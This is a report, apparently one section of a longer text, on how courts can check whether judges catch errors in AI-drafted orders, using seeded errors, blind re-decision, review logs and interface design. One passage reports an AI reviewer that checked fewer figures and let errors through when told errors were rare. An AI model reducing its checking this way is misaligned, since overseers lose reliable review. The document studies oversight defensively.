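If three drafts in 100 are wrong, a judge who spends six minutes on each draft will review for more than three hours, on average, between wrong drafts. During that time, careful reading gives the same result as a glance, so the judge may gradually speed up without deciding to. More accurate software would lengthen the gaps between errors, which could make the remaining errors harder to catch.

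The Parliament Magazine describes a 2018 crash in the United States in which a self-driving car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg. The car had been driving itself for just under 20 minutes, long enough, according to the magazine, for its operator to become complacent. A single crash cannot show how quickly attention usually falls, and watching a road is very different from reading a court file.

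The evidence from courts is only suggestive. The judges in Utah who approved warrants within a minute may have learned from years of sound applications not to expect problems, but they may also have been busy or have trusted a particular officer. If reviewers do pay less attention when errors are rare, they will catch a larger share of errors in an experiment where a fifth of the drafts are wrong than in a court where 3% are wrong.

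### Mistaking good writing for sound reasoning

Several judges in the focus groups had tested AI tools by asking about cases they knew well. One received an answer that identified the right case and used language from the judgment, but reversed the outcome. "If you didn't know the answer was wrong, it looked very plausible," the judge said.

When a junior lawyer's memo is confused or badly written, the judge can see that the analysis may be weak too. A language model can write smoothly even when it has misread a case or never received an important document, so the judge loses that warning. Another judge in the focus groups worried that people would stop browsing the case papers, where "you come across something that doesn't fit". A judge would be most likely to find the tenant's defence on page 143 by browsing.

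The focus groups did not measure how often fluent text misleads judges. These judges recognised the mistakes because they already knew the cases, and they could not have described errors they had failed to notice. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, cite experiments with other groups in which people relied more on wrong AI recommendations when these came with free-form text explanations.

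### The audit in Los Angeles

Worledge and colleagues studied cases at the Los Angeles County Superior Court brought by debt buyers, companies that purchase unpaid debts and try to collect them. Defendants respond to only 6% of debt collection cases there, so the court's own review is usually the only chance to catch errors in the claim. A wrong judgment can lead to deductions from the defendant's wages.

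Court staff review up to 30,000 requests for default judgment in debt cases each year. The researchers estimate that a research attorney has about four minutes to check each request against more than a dozen legal requirements. The average file in their sample had about 55 pages, so the attorney has a little over four seconds a page.

The audit covered 188 cases from 2023 and 2024, and the court had granted judgment in all of them. Three trained law students independently checked each file against the requirements, and the majority view counted as the correct answer. They spent an average of 14 minutes on a case.

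They found that 4% of the cases had defects that should have barred judgment. The claimant might have sued after the four-year time limit, for example, or failed to prove that it owned the debt. In 10% of cases, the claimant had asked for more than its original complaint allowed, so the court should have awarded a smaller sum. In 32%, the claimant should have corrected an error before getting judgment.

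About half of the cases came from a random sample of requests for judgment, which shows how the court handled all the requests it received. Of the 92 requests in this sample (96 elsewhere in the paper), six had defects that should have barred judgment. The court rejected none of the 92 on the requirements in the audit. A reviewer who caught all six defective requests would still have approved the other 86, or 93%.

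Six cases are too few to show that the court never catches such defects. If it caught 39% of them, it would still have a 5% chance of missing all six. If it caught 50%, the chance would be less than 2%, so its detection rate for these defects was probably well below 50%.

The 4% figure is also uncertain. It represents only seven or eight cases, so the true share could plausibly be from 2% to 8%. For some requirements, the students disagreed with each other on up to 12% of their answers, so a few of the defects may be arguable. The researchers used the requirements that the court was checking in September 2025, and the court may have applied some of them less strictly when it decided the earlier cases.

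Worledge and colleagues estimate that the court may grant more than a thousand erroneous default judgments in debt cases each year (4 percent of 30,000 would be 1,200). This assumes that the court's other debt cases resemble the sample, but creditors other than debt buyers may file better or worse evidence.

### The trial with law students

The researchers worked with the court's judges and attorneys to build the Default Assistant, an AI tool that checks a file against seven requirements and marks each one as satisfied or not. It also gives a short explanation with links to the passages it used, so the reviewer can check them.

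To test the tool, the researchers trained 66 law students for 80 minutes, then randomly assigned them to review cases with or without it. Each student had up to ten minutes for each of 12 cases. Both groups used the same on-screen checklist.

The results cover 408 reviews, 204 in each group, but 66 students reviewing 12 cases each would have completed 792. The paper does not explain the difference, which could affect the results if the missing reviews were not typical of the rest.

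On average, students with the Default Assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on each requirement and 25.9% faster. The paper's abstract gives the accuracy gain as 6.0%, which is the same result relative to the unaided students' score.

| Requirement | Reviews with a defect | Detection rate, unaided | Detection rate, with AI | Accuracy, unaided | Accuracy, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
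| Last payment date and time limit | 32 | 91% | 97% | 78% | 88% |
| Debtor's address | 19 | 68% | 63% | 85% | 92% |
| Request matches the complaint | 18 | 61% | 94% | 90% | 91% |
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 14 | 79% | 86% | 86% | 95% |
| Chain of ownership of the debt | 6 | 50% | 50% | 88% | 93% |
| Proof that the debtor agreed to the debt | 0 | – | – | 95% | 98% |
| Sworn declaration | 0 | – | – | 97% | 99% |

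*Each group completed 204 reviews. The detection rates here are for defects in the debt buyers' documents, not for mistakes by the AI tool.*

These percentages imply that unaided students found 67 of the 89 defects (75%) and students with the tool found 75 (84%). Six of the eight extra detections involved requests that did not match the complaint. The tool was well suited to this task, which mainly involves comparing figures in two documents.

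Worledge and colleagues warn that the changes in detection for this requirement, the last payment date and the debtor's address come from only one or two cases. That is hard to reconcile with six extra detections, unless several students reviewed the same faulty files. Either way, the rise from 61% to 94% is promising but comes from few cases, and the court should not expect the same improvement in practice. The fall for the debtor's address is even less certain, because it is a difference of one detection, from 13 to 12.

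### Fewer false alarms

Most of the improvement in accuracy came from fewer false alarms, in which students rejected a requirement that the claimant had met. The published rates imply that unaided students missed 22 defects and raised 145 false alarms, while students with the tool missed 14 defects and raised 77 false alarms. Of the 76 mistakes the tool prevented, 68 were false alarms. The false alarm rate fell from about 11% to 6%.

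Fewer false alarms would still help a court, because each one delays a valid claim and takes up staff time, and colleagues may stop listening to reviewers who raise too many. But missed defects matter more to a person facing a wrong judgment, and the evidence that the tool reduces them is much weaker than a reader would expect from the headline accuracy figure.

The experiment's rules may have exaggerated even that small improvement. When the ten minutes ran out, the website marked any unfinished requirement as satisfied, so the student missed any remaining defects. Unaided students worked more slowly, so this rule probably affected them more. The paper does not report how often students ran out of time.

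### Unaided students and the court

The unaided students caught far more of the serious defects than the court had. They rejected the case in eight of 11 reviews (73%) where defects should have barred judgment. Students using the tool did so in nine (82%). The court had rejected none of the six such cases in the sample.

The students were both stricter and more careful than the court. Without the tool, they also rejected 18% of the cases that had no such defect. Rejecting 18% of cases at random would have caught about two of the 11 defective ones, but the students caught eight, so most of their success came from telling defective cases from the rest.

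The students had more than twice as much time as court staff, and a checklist that the court does not routinely use. These advantages may have improved detection more than the AI tool did. The comparison is rough, because the researchers did not randomly assign cases to the court or the students, and the numbers are tiny. It still gives the court a good reason to try a checklist and longer reviews before concluding that it needs AI to find these defects.

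### Wrong advice that students accepted

The Default Assistant was right about 93% of the time on its own, compared with 88% for unaided students and 94% for students using it. Adding a person to the tool improved accuracy by only about one percentage point, which was not statistically significant. When judging whether the request matched the complaint, students with the tool did slightly worse than the tool alone, so they must have rejected some of its correct advice.

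The students caught most of the tool's mistakes, but they also over-relied on it, accepting some wrong recommendations on points that unaided students had judged correctly. This happened in only a few cases for each requirement, and the students gained more from the tool's correct advice than they lost from its mistakes. Still, a defendant who loses because a reviewer trusted a wrong recommendation gets no benefit from the reviewer's better decisions in other cases.

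Over-reliance could grow with daily use. The students used the tool for a few hours and knew that researchers would examine their answers. A research attorney who uses it for months might come to trust it too much, or might learn which requirements it handles badly and check those more carefully. Worledge and colleagues are planning a year-long study with the court that could show which happens.

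### What the trial can say about draft orders

The students were new to debt cases, whereas court staff may have reviewed hundreds. Experienced reviewers might find more defects without help and so gain less from the tool. They might also be better at spotting its mistakes.

The requirements were mostly factual. A reviewer can check whether a claim is within the time limit by finding a date and counting four years. Deciding whether a landlord's letter changed the terms of a lease takes more judgement, and competent lawyers could disagree. The researchers suggest that a similar tool could help with default judgments in eviction cases, where staff must search leases and rent records. That seems reasonable for checking the amount of rent owed, but the trial did not test how well reviewers assess disputed facts or legal arguments.

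It also gave students a checklist of what to look for, including the debtor's address, so they had some protection if the AI tool omitted it. A judge reading a draft order has no such list of the arguments a party might have made, so the 84% detection rate is probably too optimistic for omissions in AI drafts.

### Rejecting AI advice without removing its bias

People can reject a lot of AI advice and still absorb its errors. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues showed this in an experiment for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reported in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. They asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Germany and Italy to choose between pairs of applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier completed an arithmetic task or a game about trust.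 The professionals earned more if they chose people who had done well.

One group of professionals decided without AI. A second group received recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. A third received recommendations from an AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told the third group that relying on its AI could lead them to discriminate.

The professionals were just as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one, despite the warning. Those who decided alone somewhat favoured women. Those who used the fair AI showed no such preference, and those who used the discriminatory one favoured men. The discriminatory AI also led them to disadvantage Italian applicants. In the Commission's own summary, EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

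Yet the professionals did not follow either AI closely. Even when the AI gave one applicant a clearly better grade, they chose that person only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by following every recommendation. Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow software, rather than automation bias. The professionals often overrode the fair AI to suit their own preferences.

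The experiment tests resistance to biased advice better than it tests error detection. The professionals saw only a few facts about each applicant and had no file to check the AI's reasoning against. A judge with the full record, and time to read it, could do better.

### A trial with judges in Pakistan

The largest experiment with judges, *Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026), did not measure whether they caught AI errors. It randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges in Pakistan to three groups. The first, with 1,197 judges, received training in using JudgeGPT, a chatbot that searches about 129,000 Pakistani rulings and laws before it answers. The second received the chatbot and a general course on technology and law, and the third received only the course.

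Courts with more judges in the first group resolved more cases. At the median level of participation, the increase was 6.3% a year. Appeals per 1,000 resolved cases fell by less than 1%.

The appeal figures are reassuring, but they are weak evidence about errors that the parties did not notice or could not afford to challenge. It will also take years to find out how many of the decisions higher courts overturn.

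Mehmood and colleagues also used a language model to compare judgments that the same judge had written before and after the training. The model rated the later judgment better in about 59% of comparisons for the first group and 42% for the group without the chatbot. Two Pakistani lawyers made some of the same comparisons, and their combined view matched the model's rating in 71% of them. This is fair evidence that the writing and visible reasoning did not get worse, but someone who reads only the judgment cannot tell whether the judge overlooked a defence in the file.

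Training might reduce errors by changing what judges use JudgeGPT for. In the chat records, judges who had learned to use it asked fewer open-ended legal questions and more often used it to improve their own text. Edits are easier to check because the judge knows what they meant to write, whereas checking an answer about the law requires going back to the cases.

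## How to measure whether review is working

To check its reviewers, a court needs to know separately how often the drafts are wrong, how many of the wrong ones judges catch, and how many correct ones they reject by mistake. It will probably start with the approval rate, because software that delivers drafts to judges can usually count how many they approve, but that rate depends on all three.

### Two courts with the same approval rate

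Let *e* be the share of drafts that contain a serious error, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false alarm rate. Judges reject a share *e·d* of all drafts because they have found a real error, and a share (1 − *e*)·*f* because they think they see an error in a correct draft. They approve the rest:

approval rate = 1 − [*e·d* + (1 − *e*)·*f*]

Suppose two courts each receive 10,000 drafts a year, and judges in both wrongly reject 2% of the correct drafts. Court A has better software and more careful judges than Court B.

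| | Court A | Court B |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts with a serious error | 100 (1%) | 500 (5%) |
| Detection rate | 80% | 20% |
| Wrong drafts rejected | 80 | 100 |
| Correct drafts rejected | 198 | 190 |
| Approval rate | 97.2% | 97.1% |
| Wrong drafts approved | 20 | 400 |

The approval rates are almost equal, but Court B issues 20 times as many wrong orders. The number of errors judges catch would be no better a measure, since Court B's judges catch more of them.

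A court that knows how often its software is wrong can at least calculate the highest possible detection rate. Court B rejects 2.9% of its drafts and 5% are wrong, so its judges catch at most 58% of the errors, even if every rejection is justified. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI-written software, recommends this comparison of the override rate with the machine's measured error rate. The comparison is uninformative for Court A, because it rejects more drafts than are wrong.

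Better software may not reduce the number of wrong orders. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models a reviewer who weighs the minutes spent checking AI work against the harm of missing an error. As the AI improves, the reviewer checks less, and the share of work that goes out with an error stays the same, at 0.85% in the paper's example, until checking is no longer worthwhile. This reviewer would catch 83% of errors when 5% of drafts were wrong, but only 15% when 1% were. Real judges may not behave like this, and they should not weigh a tenant's home against minutes saved. But the model gives courts a reason to report the share of all drafts that judges wrongly approve, *e*·(1 − *d*), alongside the detection rate, *d*.

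### Seeded errors

A court can measure the detection rate directly by putting known errors into drafts and counting how many the reviewers find. If they find 80 out of 100, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 71% to 87%. That is precise enough to tell Court A from Court B, but not to show whether a training course raised detection from 80% to 85%. With 400 errors and the same detection rate, the interval would narrow to about 76% to 84%. A single judge who finds eight out of ten could have a true detection rate anywhere from 49% to 94%, so a test that small cannot rank judges.

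The seeded errors should resemble the mistakes that the software makes. If they are all citations to invented cases, the court will mainly learn how well its staff use a citation database. To test for omissions in the rent claim, someone could delete the paragraph about the tenant's defence from a sound draft and see whether the judge notices. The court should report each type of error separately, because a good average can hide a failure to notice omissions.

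The test also needs correct drafts, so that reviewers cannot score well by rejecting everything. Reviewers may learn to recognize seeded errors or warn each other about them, and managers can raise scores by choosing easy errors. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends also testing reviewers regularly without the machine's help, which would show whether they are losing the ability to do the work themselves.

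### What airports have learned

Many airports test their security staff with software that adds a picture of a bomb, gun or knife to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. Schwaninger and Wales, in *One year later*, trace the idea, which is older than airport screening, to a 1964 discussion of radar operators and industrial inspectors. When a screener presses a button to report a threat, the software immediately shows whether it had added the item. If it had, the screener has to examine the bag again without it.

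Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed almost 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They first measured the reliability of the scores, which is the share of the variation that comes from real differences between people and not from chance. About 100 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for a rough comparison of groups. Reaching 0.8, the minimum they recommend when a score has consequences for the individual, took an average of 214 images.

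The scores became less useful over time. As the average screener's detection rate rose to about 90%, it became harder to tell good screeners from very good ones. In the last six months, a reliability of 0.8 required 324 images per screener, and 82% of screeners had seen fewer than that. The screeners may have become more skilled, or may have recognised images they had seen before. The data could not separate the two explanations, and a court that reused its seeded errors would have the same problem.

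Buser and colleagues then compared the scores with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners found 79% of the items, and screeners who scored higher on the fictional images found more. But the scores were higher than the covert test results, so a screener who finds 90% of the fictional threats will probably find fewer of the real ones. A court should expect its seeded-error results to also somewhat overstate how many real errors its judges catch.

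One reason may be that some fictional items look fake. For *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) showed 83 screeners 600 images containing such items. In about one image in six, the item lay at an unnatural angle to the things around it, which made it easier to find. The overall effect was small, since without these images screeners would have missed an estimated 12.8% of threats instead of 11.7%. Seeded errors in a draft could also stand out if their style differs from the surrounding text. A court could check for this by asking lawyers who have not seen the file to guess which passages were altered.

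Airports also use fictional threats to keep screeners alert, because people are worse at finding things that rarely appear. The software at this airport added them to 2.9% of bags. If 1% of a court's drafts were already wrong and it planted errors in another 2.9%, its judges would encounter almost four times as many errors, which might help them concentrate. Their detection rate could fall again if the court stopped the tests.

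The airport research is good evidence that seeded errors can be used to measure how well people review, but it cannot predict how many errors judges will catch. A screener has the whole bag on the screen, while a judge has to compare the draft with a separate file. Buser and colleagues also had no usable data on false alarms.

### How to test judges without harming a party

Unlike a fictional bomb on a screener's screen, a false statement planted in a draft order becomes part of a real judgment if the judge misses it and signs. The test also deceives the judge and uses someone's case as test material without their consent.

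When the judge tries to sign, software could block the order before it takes effect, reveal the seeded error and replace the draft with a clean one, which the judge would review from the beginning. The block would have to be automatic, because early drafts in Mississippi and New Jersey reached the docket without the usual review. Even if the block works, a judge who has read that a tenant missed 12 payments may still think badly of the tenant after learning that it was three. A different judge should therefore decide the real case, which would use up much of the time saved by drafting with AI.

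A safer method is to invent the whole case, so that nobody has to tamper with a real one. In September 2015, the Houston Forensic Science Center began adding mock samples to its ordinary work so that analysts would not know whether they were doing casework or taking a test. The laboratory submitted 317 mock blood samples between then and July 2018, according to *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in Blood Alcohol Analysis*. *Solving Daubert's Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing* describes the programme, which covers six forensic disciplines, as a way to measure how often a laboratory gets the wrong answer.

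A court could copy a closed case, change the names, plant an error in the AI draft and put the case in a judge's queue. This would work best for cases decided on paper, such as default judgments, because a judge would quickly notice if nobody came to a hearing. Judges could agree to be tested without knowing when the tests would happen. Airport screeners also know that the software monitors them.

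Judges could instead review closed cases in a session that everyone knows is a test, or several courts could share a training set with agreed answers. Neither method puts a party at risk, and both are cheap to start. But judges will probably do better than in daily work because they know they are being tested. If they miss half the errors even then, they probably miss more in daily work. Shared sets also become less useful as the answers spread.

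Outside the courts, Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), suggests a similar test in its guidance for organisations that use AI. The ICO's *Human review* includes "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information as one way to check that human review is meaningful.

### Blind re-decision by a second judge

Seeding errors tests only for mistakes that someone thought to plant. To find unexpected ones, a court can take a random sample of signed orders and give the files to a second judge, who decides each case without seeing the draft or the result. A sample of 300 approved orders from Court B would contain about 12 wrong ones, while the same size sample from Court A would probably contain one or none. This is a good test, but reading 300 files as long as the one in the rent claim would take 2,000 hours, so most courts would have to use fewer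 cases or shorter files.

Two careful judges can also disagree without either making a mistake. The court therefore needs to know how often judges disagree when neither has used an AI draft. Suppose it randomly assigns cases to be decided with or without a draft, and a second judge decides every case from the file. If the second judge disagrees with 8% of the unaided decisions and 11% of the assisted ones, the drafts have probably changed the result in at least 3% of cases. Lijo recommends a similar comparison, in which an auditor checks work done with and without AI for errors, not knowing which is which.

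Two judges can often agree by chance when most cases have the same answer. In the Los Angeles audit, Worledge and colleagues found that two trained reviewers agreed in 92% of cases on whether the claimant had proved what the balance was when the lender wrote off the debt. But most cases met this requirement, so the reviewers would have agreed about 84% of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was only 0.50 (1 is perfect agreement). A court could therefore ask a third judge to decide when two disagree, much as the audit used the majority decision of three reviewers.

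The easiest way to weaken this check is to let the second judge see the first decision, which is likely to influence them. Houston's laboratory avoids this in its firearms section, where the second examiner does not know what the first one found. A court can also make its results look better by defining error narrowly, as an American tribunal did.

### The Board of Veterans' Appeals

The Board of Veterans' Appeals, a tribunal within the US Department of Veterans Affairs, decides about 100,000 appeals over veterans' benefits each year. Staff attorneys draft decisions for its judges. Since 1998, a second team of attorneys has checked a random sample of drafts before they go out. The programme has measured the quality of drafts since before AI drafting systems existed, though it was not designed for AI drafts.

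In *VA Disability Benefits*, Curda (2023) described the programme to Congress on behalf of its audit office, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). The team reviews about 300 drafts a month, enough to estimate the Board's accuracy to within five percentage points each month and 1.5 points over a year. In the 2022 financial year, it found errors in 144 of 1,779 drafts under the newer of the Board's two appeal procedures, for an accuracy rate of 91.9%. The team can find omissions as well as false statements. Over three years, 14% of the errors it recorded were failures to address an issue in the case, and 12% were failures to address an argument for granting the claim.

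But the team counts only errors it considers "undebatable", and the court that hears appeals from the Board is much harsher. Between 2019 and 2022, the court sent back all or part of more than 80% of the decisions it received. That figure is not the Board's overall error rate, because veterans appeal fewer than 8% of its decisions, and the court usually sends a case back because the Board did not explain its findings well enough, often with both sides' agreement.

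*New research finds flaws in veterans' claims system*, from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), reports that when veterans appealed decisions in which the Board's team had found no error, the court sent back nearly three-quarters of them. The team was apparently overlooking or excluding many of the problems that mattered to the court.

The checks did not improve the decisions either. In *Quality review of mass adjudication*, Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues (2019) used the random selection to compare checked and unchecked drafts across nearly 600,000 cases, and found no appreciable effect on appeals or reversals. They attribute this to a conflict in the team's role. The team was supposed to correct errors, but every error it recorded lowered the accuracy rate that the Board reported to Congress.

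The Board's judges can also ignore the team's corrections, and Curda found that the Board did not track whether judges made the corrections. The Board had lost the original error data for two of the four years she examined. A court that sets up a similar check should keep the measurement separate from any performance target and record what happens after a reviewer finds an error. Even a precise figure from a large random sample is of little use if reviewers leave out the errors that matter.

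### Time, source and edit logs

Software can log every review automatically, which is much cheaper than using a second judge. The simplest log compares the time a judge spends with the length of the file, as researchers did with Utah's warrant timestamps. A very short time can show that nobody read the document during that review, though the judge may have read the papers earlier. A long time is weak evidence of careful reading because it may include interruptions.

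A reviewer can miss errors in a fast review, even when the shorter time looks like a benefit of AI. Lijo compares two analysts who check the same AI-written brief, one in 34 minutes and the other in six. The faster analyst misses two wrong figures. Timing each part of a review can help show where the reviewer was less thorough. The website in the Los Angeles trial recorded how long students spent on each legal requirement, and a court could use the same method to find the checks that its staff skip.

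A log can also record which sources the reviewer opened. Lijo tested this kind of checking with an AI reviewer, not a person. When he told it that the drafts contained a tenth as many errors as they did, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief. It then let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it knew the true error rate. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes employers who said that their managers reviewed an AI system's scores, but the regulator often found evidence that the managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates.

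The most useful log entries for a court are those for documents the draft does not cite, such as the tenant's answer in the rent claim. But a judge who knows about the log can easily fake even these by clicking through the whole file in a minute.

The difference between the draft and the final order is harder to interpret. Changing "plaintiff" to "claimant" 40 times in a 1,200-word order alters more than 3% of the words but nothing important, while correcting the amount of the debt may alter a single number. A court should count changes to the result, the sums, the facts and the reasons separately from changes of style. Judges could still make unnecessary edits to look diligent, and a correct draft may need none. The ICO also recommends recording the reason whenever a reviewer overrides the AI, which can help a court find repeated faults in its software.

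Logs cannot show whether a judge noticed an error, so they may be most useful for choosing which cases to review again. A court could send more of its fastest approvals to a second judge, particularly those where nobody opened the main documents. It would still need a separate random sample of cases to estimate how many wrong orders it issues overall.

### Judicial independence and who sees the results

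Judges have good reason to worry about this kind of monitoring. A justice ministry that knew how long each judge spent on a file could press the slow ones to hurry. Officials could also use blind re-decision to identify judges who often disagree with their colleagues, even though some of those judges may be right.

The Board of Veterans' Appeals raised a similar objection when the GAO recommended that it study how consistently its judges decide cases, saying that judges should be free from pressure and that forcing them to be consistent would be inappropriate. The GAO answered that it expected some variation, but that large differences could reveal a misunderstanding of the law, which training might correct. It also pointed to the Social Security Administration, whose judges have been able since 2011 to compare their own figures with regional and national ones and see why higher reviewers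 sent their decisions back. Both agencies' judges are agency employees, however, and judges in ordinary courts often have stronger protection from outside influence.

Courts can meet much of the objection by keeping the data within the judiciary and publishing only combined results. Each judge would see their own results, but the government would not, and nobody could use them for promotion or discipline. Few courts could test each judge often enough to justify such uses anyway, since airport screeners needed more than 200 tests each before their individual scores were reliable enough to have consequences. A court with only two or three judges would have to combine its results with those of other courts, or people could guess who had done badly.

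Keeping the data within the judiciary creates another risk, because courts would be assessing their own performance. The Board reported accuracy rates of 91% to 95% for more than a decade while its review programme failed to reduce errors. Ho and Marcus, in *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer*, argue that agencies should disclose enough information for judges, policymakers and the public to verify such programmes. A court could publish its definition of an error, its sample sizes and its overall detection and false alarm rates, and let outside researchers check the anonymised data.

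Judges can work with outside researchers to measure whether review is working. In the Los Angeles audit, the court's judges and research attorneys helped the researchers write the standards for reviewing each file.

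## Designing the draft and the screen so that errors are found

If judges are missing errors, a court can change what they see and in what order. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, divides existing ideas into those that encourage people to look at the evidence themselves and those that tell people more about the AI, such as its reasons or confidence. Pushing judges towards the evidence looks more promising for draft orders, but it takes more of their time.

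The experiments on these designs tested law students, clinicians and members of the public, so the results may not apply to judges. The large trial with judges in Pakistan tested training in how to use a chatbot, not the layout of a draft.

### Citations that come before the draft

The Default Assistant, the Los Angeles tool for checking debt claims, finds its quotations before it writes a recommendation. Worledge and colleagues built it to work in five steps:

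1. Text-recognition software converts the scanned pages to text, keeping tables and headings in place.
2. For each question on the court's list, such as whether the complaint gives the date of the last payment, a search retrieves the four or ten pages closest to it in meaning.
3. A language model, GPT-4.1, copies out the sentences and tables it needs to answer the question.
4. Matching software looks for each quotation in the case file. If it finds the passage, it replaces the model's copy with the file's own words. If not, it discards the quotation.
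5. The model receives the remaining quotations and writes "satisfied" or "not satisfied", with a short explanation that cites them.

The reviewer might see that the last payment was on December 4, 2022, with the sentence quoted from the complaint and a link to page 2, where it is highlighted.

Other systems write the answer and its citations together, or write the answer first and look for support afterwards. Worledge and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Slobodkin and colleagues in which finding the evidence first led to fewer unsupported claims than writing both together.

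The fourth step should catch an invented quotation, because nothing in the file matches it. The same check could have caught the four phrases that the Mississippi order wrongly attributed to a state law, if the software had been able to search the law's text.

The matching step does not help when the search misses evidence. The search rarely missed relevant pages in the cases used to develop the tool, but the developers had adjusted its wording on those same cases. Those files were also much shorter, on average, than the 200-page rent file. If the search returns ten pages of the rent file, the model answers that question without the other 190, which could easily include page 143.

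A recommendation can also be wrong even when every quotation is real. A draft could accurately quote the lease's rent clause and conclude that the tenant owes the full amount, although the landlord had later agreed to accept less. If text-recognition software reads a 3 as an 8 in a scanned document, the quotation will match the converted text, and the reviewer will notice the error only by looking at the original page.

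One easy addition would be a list, next to the draft, of every document in the file that the draft does not cite. In the rent claim, the list would include the tenant's answer. The judge would still have to open the answer, but would know it existed. The list would be less useful in a large commercial case, where most documents are irrelevant and a draft might leave out hundreds of them.

### Explanations that the judge can check

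Experiments on over-reliance that Worledge and colleagues cite, including one by Bansal and colleagues (2021), suggest that explanations can make wrong advice more persuasive. The reasons in a draft order may therefore make a wrong conclusion harder for a judge to spot. Another of the experiments, by Kim and colleagues (2025), suggests that people rely less on a language model's wrong answers when they receive evidence they can check.

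*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions only if it helps the person verify the answer. It lists 29 tests of AI explanations and asks whether the person and the AI together did better than either alone. In 24 of the tests, the explanation did not let people check the answer, and none of these clearly showed that explanations helped. Four of the 24 involved predicting reoffending or deciding on pretrial detention. In the remaining five tests, people could check the answer, and the person and the AI together did better than either alone every time.

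The pattern is striking but probably overstated. Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves, after the results were known. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed data from one of the five successful studies and concluded that its participants had probably done well partly because they knew things the AI did not.

Fok and Weld use a maze to explain their theory. If an AI draws a path to the exit, anyone can quickly check that it crosses no walls. But a wrong path doesn't prove that the maze has no exit. A judge reviewing a draft has the same difficulty with negative statements. A single page can prove that the tenant raised a defence, but to confirm that the tenant raised none, the judge has to read everything the tenant filed. A drafting system could therefore mark statements such as "the defendant has not disputed the amount" for the judge to check against the file, and link them to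 everything the defendant filed.

### Highlighting instead of summaries

A summary replaces the document, so the reader cannot see what it leaves out. Highlighting directs the reader to particular passages but leaves the rest of the page visible, including any qualification in the next sentence.

Nielsen and colleagues (2024) compared AI highlighting with AI summaries among 206 law students working on legal complaints. Worledge and colleagues report that, in that study, highlighting cut the time the students needed by 30% without a measured drop in quality. Summaries alone made the students neither faster nor better. This is a good reason for a court to try highlighting first, particularly since many judges and clerks now ask AI tools for summaries.

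Highlighting still depends on the software choosing the right passages. A reader who trusts the highlights may skip unmarked pages and miss page 143, just as someone reading a summary would. A court could test this by removing the highlight from an important passage in some closed cases and counting how many reviewers still find it.

Highlighting needs to show a judge the passages that prove or disprove a fact. In several of the unsuccessful tests that Fok and Weld list, coloured text instead showed which words had influenced the AI's prediction. That may help an engineer find a fault in the software.

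### Checklists with no default answer

A checklist splits the decision to sign into smaller questions, and the judge or research attorney has to answer each one. It can expose an omission because the questions come from the law rather than from the draft. If one question is whether the landlord agreed to any change in the rent, the reviewer has to look for an agreement even if the draft does not mention one.

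A checklist may be one reason the unaided law students in Los Angeles did better than the court, but the trial did not measure its effect separately. In medicine, *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* (2020) describes a study in which a checklist improved medical students' diagnoses in written cases. Training people to watch for their own biases had less consistent results, and in one study it did not reduce students' errors.

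The Los Angeles website counts unfinished items as satisfied. In a live court, that rule would produce findings for the claimant just because the judge ran out of time. An unanswered item on the form should stay blank and prevent the judge from signing. The form could also require a page number for each answer, which would make it harder to tick every box without opening the file. For the rent claim, one item should require the reviewer to list everything the tenant filed.

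Checklists work best for routine claims, where the law sets out what the claimant must prove. They are less useful for an unusual defence that nobody thought to include. They can also make the court's practice harder to change. Some Los Angeles judges are considering a stricter reading of the rules on hearsay (second-hand evidence), which would require rewriting the relevant questions, searches and instructions in the software. Worledge and colleagues designed the tool so that staff can change one requirement without rebuilding the others, but they still regard this problem as unsolved.

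### Deciding before seeing the draft

A judge who writes down a provisional view before opening the draft can compare the two. If their results differ, one of them contains an oversight.

Experiments by Agudo and colleagues with mock criminal cases show the promise and the main weakness of having people judge a case before they see the AI's rating. In the first experiment, when the AI's rating was wrong, 66% of participants who judged the case before seeing the rating were right, compared with 37% of those who judged it afterwards. But once the first group had seen the rating and had to confirm or change their answer, only 43% were right, which was not significantly better than the 34% in the other group. A second experiment, with 260 people and nine cases each, had a similar result.

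Most of the people who changed their minds did not adopt the AI's answer. Of the 74 who judged first, 32 ended with the right answer, ten accepted the wrong rating and 32 chose a "medium" probability of guilt. A judge deciding the rent claim has to grant or refuse the order, so it is hard to tell how such wavering would affect real judgments.

The layout may have contributed to the problem, since the final screen asked people to confirm or modify the AI's rating instead of their own. A court could reverse this by keeping the judge's provisional view on the screen and asking whether anything in the draft is a reason to change it. Agudo and colleagues suggest going further by using the AI only for a second opinion and asking another person to resolve any disagreement. They also cite a 2019 experiment by Green and Chen in which people predicting defendants' behaviour were most accurate when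 they made one prediction before seeing the algorithm's and another afterwards. The order of the steps can therefore help, but a court should not assume that a judge whose first view is correct will keep it after reading a wrong draft.

Judges need to read the file to form an honest provisional view, and a judge without time for that might write a token sentence and then adopt the draft. The method is more realistic for short files, or for cases where the judge has already heard both sides and can write down a result before opening the draft.

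### Prompts that make the judge stop and think

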